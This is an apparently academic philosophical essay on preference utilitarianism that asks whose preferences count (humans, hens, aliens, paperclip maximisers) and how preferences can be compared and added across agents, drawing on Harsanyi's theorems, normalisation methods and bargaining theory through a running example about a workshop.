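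The paper was written before AI systems could hold long conversations and carry out complicated tasks on their own. These systems can say what they prefer, so it is no longer obvious that nobody could find out what an AI system wants. But their statements, like Jack's about wanting to quit smoking, are evidence of what they want only if we assume something about how words relate to wants. Even if a system reported its goals reliably, that would not show whether it feels anything when it fails to reach them.

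Mira's controller, which keeps soil damp, is far simpler, but the same disagreement can affect her decision. If she leaves the controller out, she builds as long as the animals' common weight, w, is below 0.17. If she thinks agency is enough and counts the controller's +1.0 in full, her total becomes 1.6 − 3.5w, and the break-even weight rises to about 0.46. If each hen counted for 0.4 of a person, for example, counting the controller would change her decision from not building to building.

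## Deciding who counts by similarity to humans

Tests of reasoning or self-awareness exclude some humans, and a test of agency may include an irrigation controller. Many people would say that a newborn baby counts because it is human, and that the controller doesn't because it is nothing like a human. "Like a human" can refer to a being's species, the nature typical of its kind, its own mind, or its relationships with people, and these criteria give different lists of whose preferences count.

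| What has to be similar | Newborn baby | Human with a severe, lifelong cognitive impairment | Hen | Rational alien |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species | Counts | Counts | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Typical nature | Counts | Counts | Doesn't count | Counts |
| Mind | Counts to some degree | Counts to some degree | Depends on the features compared | Depends on the features compared |
| Relationships | Counts if somebody has a tie to it | Counts if somebody has a tie to them | Usually doesn't count | Doesn't count before contact |

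### Loyalty to the species

If Mira gives full weight to every human and none to anything else, her total is +0.6 and she builds the workshop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* describes a defence of this policy by Scanlon, who holds that humans have a strong reason to treat anyone born to human parents as an equal, whatever that person can do. Nobody then has to measure abilities. But only humans have this reason. A Martian would lack it because the Martian has no tie of birth to a severely impaired person.

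In *The Human Prejudice*, the philosopher Bernard Williams (2006) defends partiality to humans at length. He begins by denying that the universe has a point of view from which anything is important or unimportant. People can therefore favour humans because humans matter more to us, which is hardly surprising, without claiming that humans matter more in some absolute sense. When we hear that human beings are in a burning building, we send help without asking how rational they are.

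When critics ask why being human should matter, Williams asks why self-awareness or rationality should. We value these qualities, but we also value human beings, and anyone who says the world is simply better for containing rational creatures is again judging from the point of view of the universe.

Singer would answer that suffering is what ultimately matters. Utilitarians sometimes explain this by imagining an ideal observer who takes in all the world's suffering equally. Williams thinks that anyone who did this for even a few seconds would find it unbearable and, if guided by it, would destroy the planet. This is a weak objection to preference utilitarianism, because an observer who took in everyone's preferences would also see how much most creatures want to keep living. Our inability to feel all the world's suffering also doesn't show that some of it doesn't matter.

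Williams's argument about aliens is better. Suppose that wise and benevolent visitors, with long experience of running peaceful societies, conclude that things would go better without our cultural peculiarities, or without us. People who accept only principles that any rational being could share might have to collaborate with the visitors. Others would resist in the name of humanity. Williams thinks the resisters would be appealing to loyalty to their species, an ethical idea we already use whenever we give someone special consideration for being human. We rarely spell it out because no other species on Earth can appeal to the same idea. He ends by asking readers which side they are on.

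McMahan doubts that species membership can support this kind of loyalty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that being human, unlike belonging to a nation, doesn't shape anyone's sense of identity, any more than being an animal rather than a plant does. The arrival of aliens might change that, but a strong loyalty isn't necessarily justified. A government fighting an unjust war could also ask its citizens which side they were on.

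Williams's partiality fits a personal utility function more easily than a theory meant for everyone. Mira can give humans extra weight while a Martian gives extra weight to Martians, and neither has to think the other is mistaken. But her loyalty to humans doesn't determine how much extra weight they should get. Williams accepts that opponents of speciesism often have a point about particular policies towards animals. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism*, defends Williams's outlook and also finds the arguments against factory farming utterly convincing. If Mira gave each hen a weight of 0.3 out of ordinary humane concern, the hens' share would be −0.9, enough to outweigh the humans' +0.6.

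### The charge of speciesism

Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in the 1970s, and Singer made it popular. *Science and Speciesism* quotes Singer's definition of it as a prejudice in favour of one's own species and against others. Singer compares speciesism to racism and sexism. A racist gives less weight to someone's pain because of a trait irrelevant to how much the pain matters, and Singer thinks that people who discount a pig's pain because it is a pig's make the same mistake.

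Williams replies that racists and sexists, when challenged, have usually offered further reasons, such as false claims about the intelligence of the people they mistreated, while "It's a human being" seems to work as a reason without further support. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu objects that this is an accident of history, since racists could have appealed to race alone. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these prejudices have actually worked. That is a fair reading, but it makes the contrast a weak argument. A racist who offered no further reason would be no better than a racist who offered a bad one, and Williams himself concedes that the difference doesn't prove that favouring humans is not a prejudice.

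He also points out that oppressed people come to speak for themselves, whereas animals never will, so humans will always act as their trustees. This difference is real, but it hardly supports giving animals less weight, because we normally expect trustees to be especially careful with the interests of those who can't complain.

In a passage that Cushing quotes, the philosopher Bonnie Steinbock objects that we don't treat animals differently merely because they have fur and feathers, since they also differ from us in ways that could be morally relevant. Such differences explain why hens don't get a vote, but the explanation depends on hens' abilities rather than their species, so it doesn't protect a human whose abilities are no greater than a hen's. In *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality*, Steinbock also observes that an earlier essay by Williams based human equality largely on the capacities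 to feel pain and affection, which are not unique to humans.

Some critics object to the comparison between speciesism and racism. Jacobin's *Peter Singer’s Race Problem* (2015) calls the treatment of animals horrendous but denies that we can equate it with the oppression of people. Singer's argument, however, requires only that both involve discounting an interest for an irrelevant reason, not that they be equal. Director (2020), in *Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement*, argues that a person can believe in speciesism without being prejudiced, and that rejecting racism therefore doesn't commit anyone to rejecting speciesism. If this is right, defenders of speciesism shouldn't be dismissed as prejudiced, but their view could still be false.

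A more damaging criticism concerns Singer's principle that we should give equal consideration to like interests. Kagan (2015), in *What's Wrong with Speciesism*, argues that Singer fails to show that speciesism is a mere prejudice. Jaquet, in a reply with the same title, presents Kagan's objection as a dilemma about the word "like". If two interests are alike when they make an equal difference to wellbeing, the principle faces apparent counterexamples. For example, many people think that an innocent prisoner's misery matters more than the equal misery of a prisoner who is being justly punished for a horrible crime. If interests are alike only when they are the same in every morally relevant way, the principle is hard to deny, but it leaves open whether being human is morally relevant.

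Singer chose the reading based on wellbeing and replied that his principle allows punishment, because punishment deters crime. Jaquet points out that this explains why we should punish the guilty, not why their pain should count for less. He thinks a better argument against speciesism starts from properties that are merely biological, meaning that they imply nothing about a being's mind. Skin colour and foot size are examples. Jaquet argues as follows:

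1. If two beings differ only in merely biological ways, their equal interests deserve equal weight.
2. Species is a merely biological property, since there are humans with almost every level of mental ability.
3. So the equal interests of humans and other animals deserve equal weight.

Jaquet borrows an example from the philosopher James Rachels, who discussed a story in which pupils on Earth torment a teacher from Mars. The teacher's mind is just like a human's, and only his body is different. Jaquet also suggests that parents are justified in favouring their own children because of the bond and the responsibility they have taken on, rather than a biological tie. A mother with one biological and one adopted child shouldn't give the biological child's interests more weight.

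The argument works well for the teacher, but it less clearly covers hens, whose minds differ from ours as much as their bodies do. When Jaquet discusses whether a man of 25 has a stronger claim to a heart transplant than a man of 90, he says that his principle does not apply to people who differ psychologically. It should then not apply to Mira and a hen either. The argument rules out preferring an impaired human to an animal with the same mental abilities merely because of species, but someone who thinks that simpler minds count for less could accept its first step and still give hens little weight.

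### Typical natures and possible persons

An account based on a kind's typical nature could include every human without relying on loyalty. Scanlon suggests that our actions must be justifiable to any being of a kind that can normally respond to reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that "normally" is not a statistical claim here, so humans would still be a rational kind even if an illness took away most people's reason. On this view, humans and rational Martians would have to respect impaired members of each other's kind.

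McMahan calls it "moral alchemy" to infer how we should treat an atypical member of a species from what most members are like. The account does seem to base a being's status on traits that belong to others of its species. If that were the only route to full status, a chimpanzee born with an adult human's mind would have the status of an ordinary chimpanzee, so the account's defenders have to add that actually being rational is enough too.

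Kagan's modal personhood depends instead on whether the individual could have been a person. Kagan suggests that most people hold this view and are not really speciesists, though he isn't confident that the view can be adequately defended. In *On 'Modal Personism'*, McMahan points out that Kagan's official category leaves out beings that can still become persons. So an infant born without most of its brain, who might have been a person but now never will be, would have a status that a healthy newborn lacks, which McMahan finds impossible to believe.

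Kagan could add potential persons to the category, and he also suggests that those who are or were closer to being persons might count for more. But a mature foetus may then count for more than a severely impaired adult, because it will probably become a person soon. Dogs are also a problem for the view, since McMahan thinks gene insertion might one day do for other dogs what the vitamin did for Kagan's golden retriever. If this possibility gives dogs a higher status, the view no longer shows that humans are special.

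McMahan also doubts that many severely impaired people could have been persons. He thinks that each of us is essentially a conscious mind, not a human organism, so if a brain lost the basis for rationality before it could support consciousness, no one yet existed who could have become rational. This argument depends on a disputed theory of personal identity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David DeGrazia raises an objection that does not depend on that theory. He asks why bad luck should confer moral status, even if severe impairment is bad luck. Bad luck may give us a reason to help someone, but only if that person already matters.

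### Relationships with people

Most people meet severely impaired humans as somebody's daughter or brother. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one account on which close relatives have a duty to treat such a person as an equal, and everyone else has to respect that duty. Like counting the parents' preferences, this does not protect an orphan whom nobody loves.

The philosophers Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum base who counts on the capacity for a relationship, not on having an actual one. Babies have this capacity because someone could bring them up and, with help, they can do incomplete versions of what adults do. An abandoned baby would therefore still count, but a human who could never learn to copy any such activity would not, even if conscious.

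The encyclopedia's entry suggests a more practical approach, presuming that every human has full moral status. It is very hard to tell what an unresponsive person can understand, and wrongly excluding someone would be terrible. The presumption may also partly make itself true. People naturally talk to and touch other humans in ways that invite a response, and relatives and carers report learning more about a person's moods and wishes the longer they spend together. This is a good reason for caution, and some of it applies to dogs, but it helps less with hens, whose bodies and ways of communicating are further from ours.

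Suppose relationships decided who counts at all, and Mira knows the neighbour and owns the dog but has no tie to the stranger or the hens. Her total would then be 1.0 − 0.6 − 0.5 = −0.1, and she would keep the garden. She would be leaving out a human being for being a stranger, which is the opposite of what most people want from an appeal to common humanity. More plausibly, relationships add duties towards beings that already count. Mira has to feed her dog and doesn't have to feed a fox, but kicking the fox would be just as bad for the fox.

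### Weighing minds by their likeness to ours

One could instead weight each being by how similar its mind is to a human's, or to one's own. The case for this starts from the fact that each of us is directly aware of only one mind. When a dog yelps after someone steps on its paw, we think it is in pain partly because its behaviour and nervous system resemble ours. A computer program that printed "ouch" would be much less convincing evidence of pain.

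This supports using similarity to humans as evidence that an animal has experiences, which is different from treating similarity as what matters. Suppose Mira became certain that an octopus suffers as intensely as a dog. If similarity was only evidence, she could now ignore it and give the octopus's suffering the same weight as the dog's. If similarity itself determines the weight, the octopus's suffering still counts for less because its mind is less like a human's.

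Weighting others by their similarity to oneself also favours one's own group. Mira's mind probably has more in common with that of a colleague who shares her language and opinions than with that of a shepherd on another continent, so the shepherd's toothache would matter less. She could compare everyone with an average human instead, but then people with unusual minds would count for less. She could also give all humans a weight of 1 and use the scale only for other beings, but she would then be relying on species membership again.

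A species without a sense of humour could judge other beings' experiences by their similarity to its own and conclude that human laughter was worth little. We would think its members had overlooked something good, and we have no better reason than they would to suppose that everything unlike our own experience is worthless.

The weights also depend on which features Mira compares. The scores below are invented, and a score of 1 means "just like a typical human adult".

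| Feature | Dog | Hen |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.1 | 0 |
| Planning ahead | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Pain and fear | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Attachment to companions | 0.7 | 0.4 |

If she averages the scores for language and planning, the dog's weight is 0.2 and each hen's is 0.05. The average for pain and attachment gives weights of 0.8 and 0.6. With the humans at full weight and the controller left out, her totals are:

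language and planning: 0.6 − (0.5 × 0.2) − (3.0 × 0.05) = +0.35

pain and attachment: 0.6 − (0.5 × 0.8) − (3.0 × 0.6) = −1.6

She builds in the first case and keeps the garden in the second, although the animals are the same. If she combines the two averages, with weight *a* on language and planning and 1 − *a* on pain and attachment, the total is −1.6 + 1.95*a*, so she builds only if *a* is more than about 0.82. To choose *a*, she needs a reason why some features matter more than others. Once she has that reason, she can weigh the features directly, regardless of whether humans have them.

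### Agents with alien goals

Suppose aliens arrive who reason well and talk to us fluently, but want only to compute more digits of pi. A rule based on species excludes them, while one based on rational nature includes them. A rule based on how similar their minds are to ours gives no single answer, because they reason like us but have different goals.

A goal shouldn't be ignored just because it is strange. A human mathematician who devoted her life to pi would count as much as anyone else, and most people have some pursuit that would look pointless to an outsider. If the aliens are conscious and care about their project, Mira would need some other reason to treat their disappointment as less important than the mathematician's.

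A paperclip maximiser, an imaginary artificial agent whose only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips, is a harder case. If it hoped for more paperclips and was miserable when a paperclip factory closed, many people would feel some sympathy for it and might make it a few. The sympathy mostly disappears if we instead imagine an automated factory that ingeniously turns steel into paperclips but has no feelings. Yet the two machines rank outcomes in the same way. Anyone who responds to them differently is counting something besides preferences, most likely consciousness or emotion.

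It is also unclear how to be benevolent towards a maximiser. Being kind to a person usually means improving their health, comfort or company. A maximiser may want none of these except as a means to more paperclips. If we gave it pleasure, we would be giving it what we value. To give it what it values, we would have to make paperclips, perhaps on a distant planet where it would never learn of them. If its body contained enough steel for more paperclips than it could ever make by working, the kindest thing might be to melt it down and make them.

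A human friend, too, might sincerely prefer that you give money to a cause than buy her a holiday, and insisting on the holiday would put your idea of her good ahead of hers. But following preferences without limit also has drawbacks. Of the people who would make a few paperclips for a lonely machine, few would close a hospital to make more, however strongly the machine wanted them. They may give its preference very little weight, or they may have other values, which belong in V, that limit what they will do for it.

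### Whether numbers should decide

If maximisers have any fixed weight above zero, enough of them can outweigh humanity. Suppose a trillion of them want to turn the Earth into paperclips. Each would gain 0.01, while each of eight billion humans would lose 1. At full weight, the maximisers' gain is 10 billion, which is more than the humans' loss of 8 billion. If each maximiser counts for a thousandth of a person, the humans' loss is larger, but more than 800 trillion maximisers would still outweigh it.

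One can accept this result, as a strict preference utilitarian would. Many people feel it is wrong for the fate of the Earth to depend on which kind of agent reproduces faster, but in other cases we do let numbers count. It is worse for ten hens to be miserable than for one, and most people would save a large crowd before a small one.

If the disputed thing is divisible, such as the matter in a galaxy, the two sides could share it. If the maximisers made up 99.9 per cent of the population, they could take 99.9 per cent of the matter and leave humans the rest. This is much better for humans than losing everything, but it still rewards whichever side makes more agents.

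Another possibility is to cap the combined weight of agents that want the same outcome. If Mira counted her ten hens as one, with the dog at full weight, her total would be 0.6 − 0.5 − 0.3 = −0.2. But this would be unfair to the hens, because each of the ten would suffer her own loss. A cap is easier to defend for the maximisers, who all want the same pile of paperclips and have no lives of their own at stake. In Dworkin's terms, their preferences are external. However, a cap would also treat a million people who want to save the same forest as one person.

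### Protection through human preferences

Beings with no weight of their own can still affect the sum if humans care about them. Suppose Mira leaves out the dog and gives the hens a weight of zero, but the neighbour and the stranger each mind a hen's loss a tenth as much as an equal loss of their own. The hens would lose a total of 3.0, so the two humans would lose an extra 0.3 each. This lowers the human total from +0.6 to zero, the same result as if each hen had counted for a fifth of a person.

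The hens' protection therefore depends on how many people care and how much. A panda with millions of admirers might have more influence than any person, while a rat might have none. The arrangement also conflicts with Harsanyi's proposal to exclude external preferences, such as a wish that hens do well, from the social sum. Excluding such goodwill to avoid double counting would remove the hens' only protection.

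A similar dispute concerns "coherent extrapolated volition", which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. He suggested giving a superintelligent AI the goal of doing what humans would agree they wanted if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. The standard version starts only from the wishes of humans who exist now. Moret argues in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* that it should start from the wishes of all sentient beings.

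Defenders of the standard version reply that if animals deserve consideration, humans who thought about it long enough would want to give it to them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell adds that it is hard to justify building a machine that cares about animals more than humans do. Moret asks us to imagine a version that extrapolates only the wishes of men, or only those of the chief executive of the company that builds the AI. On reflection, men might care about women as much as about themselves, but women would have good reason not to rely on that. Moret thinks animals have even less reason to rely on humans, who tend to care less about beings unlike themselves and who already run factory farms. If humans went on to settle other planets or create many digital minds, the suffering they overlooked could be enormous.

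The comparison shows that indirect protection is insecure, but it might still work, because better-informed humans might give hens a great deal of weight. But the AI's designers would have to choose whose wishes it starts from, because it cannot consult those wishes until that choice is made. Moret allows that the standard version might still be the better one to attempt in practice, for other reasons.

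It is hard to say what extrapolating a hen's wishes would mean. A person who knew more and thought faster could still be recognisably the same person, with many of the same concerns. A hen that understood agriculture and could reflect on its own life would have lost most of what made it a hen, and we probably could not learn from its opinions what the hens in Mira's garden want. The designers might do better to use the hens' present wants, such as avoiding pain and having somewhere to scratch, and to extrapolate only the wishes of beings that can reflect on what they want.

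## Comparing and adding preferences across agents

Once Mira has decided whose preferences count and what each agent wants, she still can't simply add up the numbers in her table. The neighbour's choices between lotteries fix the ratios between his gains and losses, but not the size of his unit. She can double every number on his scale and still describe the same preferences, and no choice he could make would show which scale is right. But doubling changes his loss from the workshop from −0.6 to −1.2, and the sum for the three humans falls from +0.6 to 1.0 − 1.2 + 0.2 = 0. If she triples his numbers, the sum becomes negative and she keeps the garden.

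Mira would not need to compare units if at least one person preferred the workshop and nobody preferred the garden. Building would then be a Pareto improvement. Tomasik says that economists' concepts of efficiency cover only Pareto improvements and potential Pareto improvements, in which the winners could compensate the losers but need not. Mira's choice, like most, would hurt somebody. But anyone who always favours Pareto improvements and ranks risks consistently is already committed to a way of settling conflicts between people's preferences.

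### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Harsanyi proved this in 1955. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a version of his theorem with three conditions:

1. Each individual's ranking of risky prospects obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The moral ranking of those prospects obeys them too.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is morally at least as good. If it is also better for someone, it is morally better.

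For a preference utilitarian, "better for someone" means that the person prefers it. If all three conditions hold, there is a weighted sum of the individual utilities, with a positive weight for each person, that ranks every prospect exactly as the moral ranking does:

W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

The proof is short for two people. Put the neighbour's worst outcome at 0 and his best at 1, and do the same for the stranger. Let f(x, y) be the moral value of an outcome that puts the neighbour at x and the stranger at y, with f(0, 0) = 0. Now compare two ways of tossing a coin:

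- Heads puts the neighbour at x and the stranger at y, and tails leaves both at 0.
- Heads puts the neighbour at x and leaves the stranger at 0, and tails leaves the neighbour at 0 and puts the stranger at y.

Under both arrangements, the neighbour has an even chance of x and the stranger has an even chance of y. Each is therefore indifferent between them, and condition 3 makes them morally equal. By condition 2, the value of a coin toss is the average value of its two results, so:

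½f(x, y) + ½f(0, 0) = ½f(x, 0) + ½f(0, y)

f(x, y) = f(x, 0) + f(0, y)

A utility of x means that the neighbour is indifferent between this outcome and a lottery that gives him his best outcome with probability x and his worst otherwise. If the stranger's utility stays at 0 throughout, condition 3 makes the outcome and the lottery morally equal too, so f(x, 0) = x × f(1, 0). The same reasoning for the stranger gives f(0, y) = y × f(0, 1). If we write a for f(1, 0) and b for f(0, 1), the moral value of any outcome is ax + by.

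The theorem requires only that a and b be positive, so Mira could set a at 1 and b at 1,000 and still meet every condition. She also can't separate the weights from the units, because doubling the neighbour's scale and halving a gives the same sum. "Equal weights" therefore means nothing until she has chosen a unit for each person. But she can't meet the conditions and refuse to compare the two people. Her choices will imply some rate of exchange between the neighbour's losses and the stranger's gains, even if she thinks that no such rate exists. Harsanyi compared this to the way a rational gambler must act as if she assigned probabilities to events, however little she knows about them.

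Each condition on the moral ranking has critics. The economist Peter Diamond objected to condition 2. If a single dose of medicine could save either of two people, many of us would rather toss a coin than hand it to one of them. But if it makes no moral difference which of them gets the dose, condition 2 implies that the coin toss is no better. For Mira, the theorem applies only to the preference term. She can include this kind of fairness in V, and her ranking as a whole doesn't have to meet condition 3 either, since she may want to save a forest that nobody else cares about.

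Condition 3 also causes trouble when people disagree about probabilities. Suppose the neighbour and the stranger each stake 1 unit on tomorrow's weather. The neighbour thinks the probability of rain is 0.8 and bets on it, while the stranger thinks it is 0.2 and bets against it. Each expects to gain 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 units, so condition 3 counts the bet as a moral improvement. But if the two have equal weight, one's gain cancels the other's loss whatever the weather, so the bet is not an improvement.

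Broome discusses this conflict in a chapter of Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark's *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism* (2008). He concludes that unanimous preferences should decide between outcomes but not between risky prospects. If so, the proof fails at the step that uses coin tosses, and the case for adding must rest on something other than people's preferences. Mira could keep the sum by evaluating everyone's prospects with her own probabilities, but she would then be overruling what both bettors want.

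Harsanyi also relied on a theorem by the economist Marcus Fleming that does not involve risk. Its main condition is that when two outcomes differ only in how they affect two people, which one is better does not depend on anyone else's situation. Mira could then use a small gain for the stranger as her unit, find the gains for each other person that are morally equal to it, and count how many such gains each outcome contains. The outcome with the higher count is better. This produces a sum, but she has to know which gains are morally equal before she counts them.

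### The impartial observer

Harsanyi's other argument, from 1953, starts from impartiality. Weymark (2013), in the encyclopedia entry *Harsanyi, John C. (1920–2000)*, explains that Harsanyi identified a person's ethical preferences with those she would have if she thought she had an equal chance of being anyone in society, with that person's tastes and values as well as their circumstances. As in Persson's repair of Hare's argument, a rational observer then maximises her expected utility, which is everyone's average:

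(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

For the three humans in Mira's example, the average change from building is 0.6/3 = +0.2, so the observer would build. As long as the number of people stays the same, ranking options by average gives the same order as ranking them by sum.

However, the observer has to put everyone on one scale before she can take an average. Suppose that on her own scale she gives utility t to being the neighbour at his best and b to being the neighbour at his worst. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that a utility of x on his scale becomes b + (t − b)x on hers. The constant b drops out when she compares options, and t − b acts as his weight. An observer who thinks the neighbour's life has higher highs and lower lows might make t − b twice as large, and she would then get an average of zero where the first observer got +0.2. The veil of ignorance prevents her from favouring herself, but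 it doesn't determine how much the neighbour's preferences matter compared with the stranger's.

Harsanyi thought that all observers would agree once they understood the task. People value different things because different causes have shaped them, and he argued that if we include those causes in the description of each life, everyone will rank the lives in the same way. Broome replies that explaining a disagreement doesn't remove it. He would rather be a philosopher with a philosopher's values than an economist with an economist's values, and many economists may prefer the reverse. If there is a truth about which life is better, well-informed observers might converge on it, but then that truth, rather than their preferences, would determine what is good.

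One of Harsanyi's own examples supports the same conclusion. He proposed to compare what he would get from a new car with what a friend would get from a new sailboat by imagining that he had his friend's hobby and skill at sailing. Broome observes that this amounts to estimating how much the friend benefits, which assumes some idea of benefit that doesn't come from Harsanyi's preferences.

Broome concludes that preference-based utilitarianism fails because preferences alone cannot support comparisons between people. This is a serious objection to the view that preferences determine everything about what is good. It is a weaker objection to the view that the preference term is one part of a person's standards, since Mira can treat her choice of units as a value of her own. But then two people could know every preference in the world, care equally about satisfying them, and still disagree about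 what to do.

### Sen and Weymark's objection

Suppose Mira had found units she was happy with. The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1976 that Harsanyi's sums still wouldn't amount to utilitarianism, and Weymark later formalised the argument. Utilitarians want to maximise total welfare, but lottery-based utilities may rise with a person's welfare without being proportional to it.

For example, let each person's utility be the square root of their welfare. If two people have 5 units of welfare each, their utilities add up to √5 + √5 ≈ 4.47. If one has 10 and the other has nothing, the sum is √10 ≈ 3.16. Total welfare is 10 in both cases, but Harsanyi's sum is higher for the equal division. A prioritarian, who thinks a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off, would also choose the equal division.

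Gustafsson and Kowalczyk accept the objection but think the theorem is still important. The same square root makes a person cautious on her own behalf, since 5 units for certain have a utility of about 2.24, while an even chance of 10 or nothing has an expected utility of about 1.58. Under Harsanyi's conditions, anyone who gives priority to the worse off must therefore also hold that caution is better for each individual. Utilitarians must accept risk neutrality, which Broome found implausible in his example about hours of philosophy.

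Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi by denying that welfare already had a definite scale. She imagines a team storing cubic packages in a room with several doorways. They can tell which of two packages is bigger by seeing which doorways each fits through. But whether one is twice as big as another has no answer until they decide whether size means side length, face area or volume. Similarly, early utilitarians could say that one life was better than another without having settled what "twice as good" meant, so Harsanyi was free to define it using lotteries. Greaves accepts the separate criticism that Harsanyi established only a weighted sum.

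Broome also finds the lottery scale the most natural. If a person would accept two chances of a loss for one chance of a gain, it makes sense to call the gain twice as big as the loss, much as we call one object twice as heavy as another if it balances two of them. Tomasik mentions a different defence by Ng, who argues that lottery utilities do match Bentham's happiness once we take into account that people can notice only differences above a certain size.

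But health economists sometimes use a different scale, asking how many years in a poor state of health would be as good as one year in a good state. If the answer is four, the poor state gets a value of 1/4. A patient who hates gambling may give that answer and still refuse any lottery that risks the poor state for a chance of the good one. The two methods would give different numbers for the same patient, and the choice between them could decide who gets treatment. Greaves may be right that the word "welfare" doesn't favour either method, but Mira would still need a moral reason to pick one.

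Gustafsson and Kowalczyk also point out an awkward consequence for anyone who can compare levels of welfare. If it makes no moral difference who has which level, Harsanyi's conditions require everyone's utility to depend on welfare in the same way, so everyone must have the same attitude to risk. Someone who separates what is good for people from what they prefer can reply that the correct attitude is the same for everyone, even though some people are too timid and others too bold. A preference utilitarian can't say this so easily, because she is trying to satisfy the timid person's preferences.

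### Normalising everyone's scale

One way to choose units is to rescale every agent's utilities so that they share some feature. Range normalisation, for example, sets each agent's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons* summarises the philosopher Daniel Hausman's argument that this is the only right way to compare how well two people's preferences are satisfied, provided that their utilities have an upper and a lower limit. If they have no limits, every option lies infinitely far from both ends of the scale, and he thinks comparison is impossible. Hausman doubts that people are comparing preference satisfaction when they compare each other's welfare in everyday life.

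The rule uses only the agents' own preferences, and nobody can claim a bigger range than anyone else. But it gives too much weight to agents that have very little at stake. If an agent's only possible outcomes are eating 62 cookies and eating 63, range normalisation puts 62 at 0 and 63 at 1, so the extra cookie matters as much as the difference between the worst and the best life a human could lead. Mira's irrigation controller benefits in the same way. If damp soil and dry soil are the only outcomes it distinguishes, its whole range is at stake in her decision, and that may be the only reason it has +1.0 in her table.

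The result also depends on which outcomes she includes. If she considers only the workshop and the garden, each agent's preferred option gets 1 and the other gets 0, so adding the scores is the same as counting votes. The humans favour the workshop by two to one. Suppose she then adds a tannery, which she doesn't intend to build and which the neighbour dreads ten times as much as the workshop. His objection to the workshop shrinks from 1 to 0.1, although he minds it as much as before. If she includes everything he could possibly fear, all his everyday preferences will count for less just because he has a vivid imagination.

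Range normalisation also rewards exaggeration. Someone who values four options at 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 1 can report 0, 0, 1 and 1, and his mild preference between the middle two will count as much as anyone's strongest preference. Variance normalisation reduces this incentive by dividing each agent's utilities by their standard deviation, a measure of their spread around the average. If the four options are equally likely, the honest report has a standard deviation of about 0.36, so the gap between his best and worst options becomes 1/0.36 ≈ 2.8. The exaggerated report has a standard deviation of 0.5, which reduces the gap to 2.

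The standard deviation depends on how likely the outcomes are, so someone has to assign them probabilities. For the cookie eater, the gap between 62 and 63 cookies is 2 if both are equally likely. If the 63rd cookie has a probability of only 1 per cent, the standard deviation falls to about 0.1 and the gap rises to about 10. So an agent would count for more by caring about something unlikely. And since two equally likely outcomes always give a gap of 2, the rule still gives the cookie eater almost as much weight as a person whose whole life is at stake.

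### Feelings and money

We could look for a common unit in what preferences feel like. Hare seems to have thought of the strength of a preference as an experience, so comparing two people's preferences would mean knowing what each of them feels. This approach has the advantage of covering hens, whose distress doesn't depend on what they can say or pay. But it leaves out the many preferences that people rarely feel. Broome, for example, would rather earn £120,000 a year than £119,950, but he doesn't have time to experience every such preference.

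A more exact version, which goes back to the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth, counts the smallest differences in pleasure that a person can notice. If the neighbour can distinguish twenty steps between silence and the noise of a saw and the stranger can distinguish ten, the noise is twice as bad for the neighbour, but only if every step matters equally, whoever notices it. The neighbour may just be better at telling his feelings apart, as a wine taster is better at telling wines apart without necessarily enjoying them more. Measuring brain activity has a similar weakness, since the same rate of neural firing might feel different in different brains. The economist Robert Sugden, in the same collection as Broome, finds it incredible that the mind keeps a single account of experience the way a firm does of its revenue.

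One easy way to measure preferences is by how much people would pay to satisfy them. Suppose Mira would pay up to £1,000 for the workshop, and the neighbour would pay up to £600 to prevent it. On this measure, her gain is bigger than his loss. Cost-benefit analysis, which governments use to judge roads and regulations, adds up gains and losses in much this way. But if the neighbour inherited a fortune, he might offer £6,000 without minding the noise any more than before. Mira could correct for his wealth by giving less weight to a rich man's pound, but she would need to know how much a pound matters to each of them, which is the comparison she was using money to make.

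Money is more useful when it is actually paid. If the neighbour would accept the workshop for £600, Mira could pay him £800, and both would prefer this to keeping the garden. This is a Pareto improvement for the two of them, so it requires no comparison between their preferences. She can't compensate the hens this way, because they can't accept or refuse payment. She could spend the money on a better henhouse, but she would have to judge for them whether it made up for losing the garden.

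### Bargaining power and equal weight

Bargaining theory tries to resolve conflicts without any common scale. The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that two rational bargainers would choose the outcome that maximises the product of their gains:

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

Here d₁ and d₂ are the utilities they would have if the talks failed. Doubling one person's scale doubles this product for every option, so the same option still has the largest product. Suppose Mira and the neighbour can share £100 if they agree on a split, and get nothing otherwise. If their utilities rise in proportion to money and Mira gets £x, the product is proportional to x(100 − x), which is largest when each gets £50.

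Now suppose Mira could destroy £60 worth of the neighbour's property, at no cost to herself, if the talks failed. An agreement would save him that £60, so his gain is now 160 − x. The product x(160 − x) is largest when Mira takes £80 and leaves him £20. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different rule, which gives both sides the same fraction of the most they could gain. It would still give Mira about £62. We could disregard threats, but we would then need a moral view about which threats are unfair.

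The bargaining approach has some merit. Many people would accept rules that give weight to everyone's preferences because they expect to do better under them than in a free-for-all, and this might explain why human societies have such rules. Preference utilitarianism then looks like an agreement among a very large coalition. But agents who can offer or withhold more would get better terms, so their preferences would count for more.

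The economist Ken Binmore reaches a similar result by a different argument. He argues that people who regularly bargain while imagining that they might be in each other's place tend to copy those who do well, so they all eventually compare preferences the same way. In Broome's account of the theory, these shared comparisons favour the powerful. If everybody prefers sunshine to rain, people come to treat a powerful person's preference for sunshine as stronger than a weak person's. Broome answers that even if the theory correctly predicts what people will believe, it gives no reason to think the belief is true.

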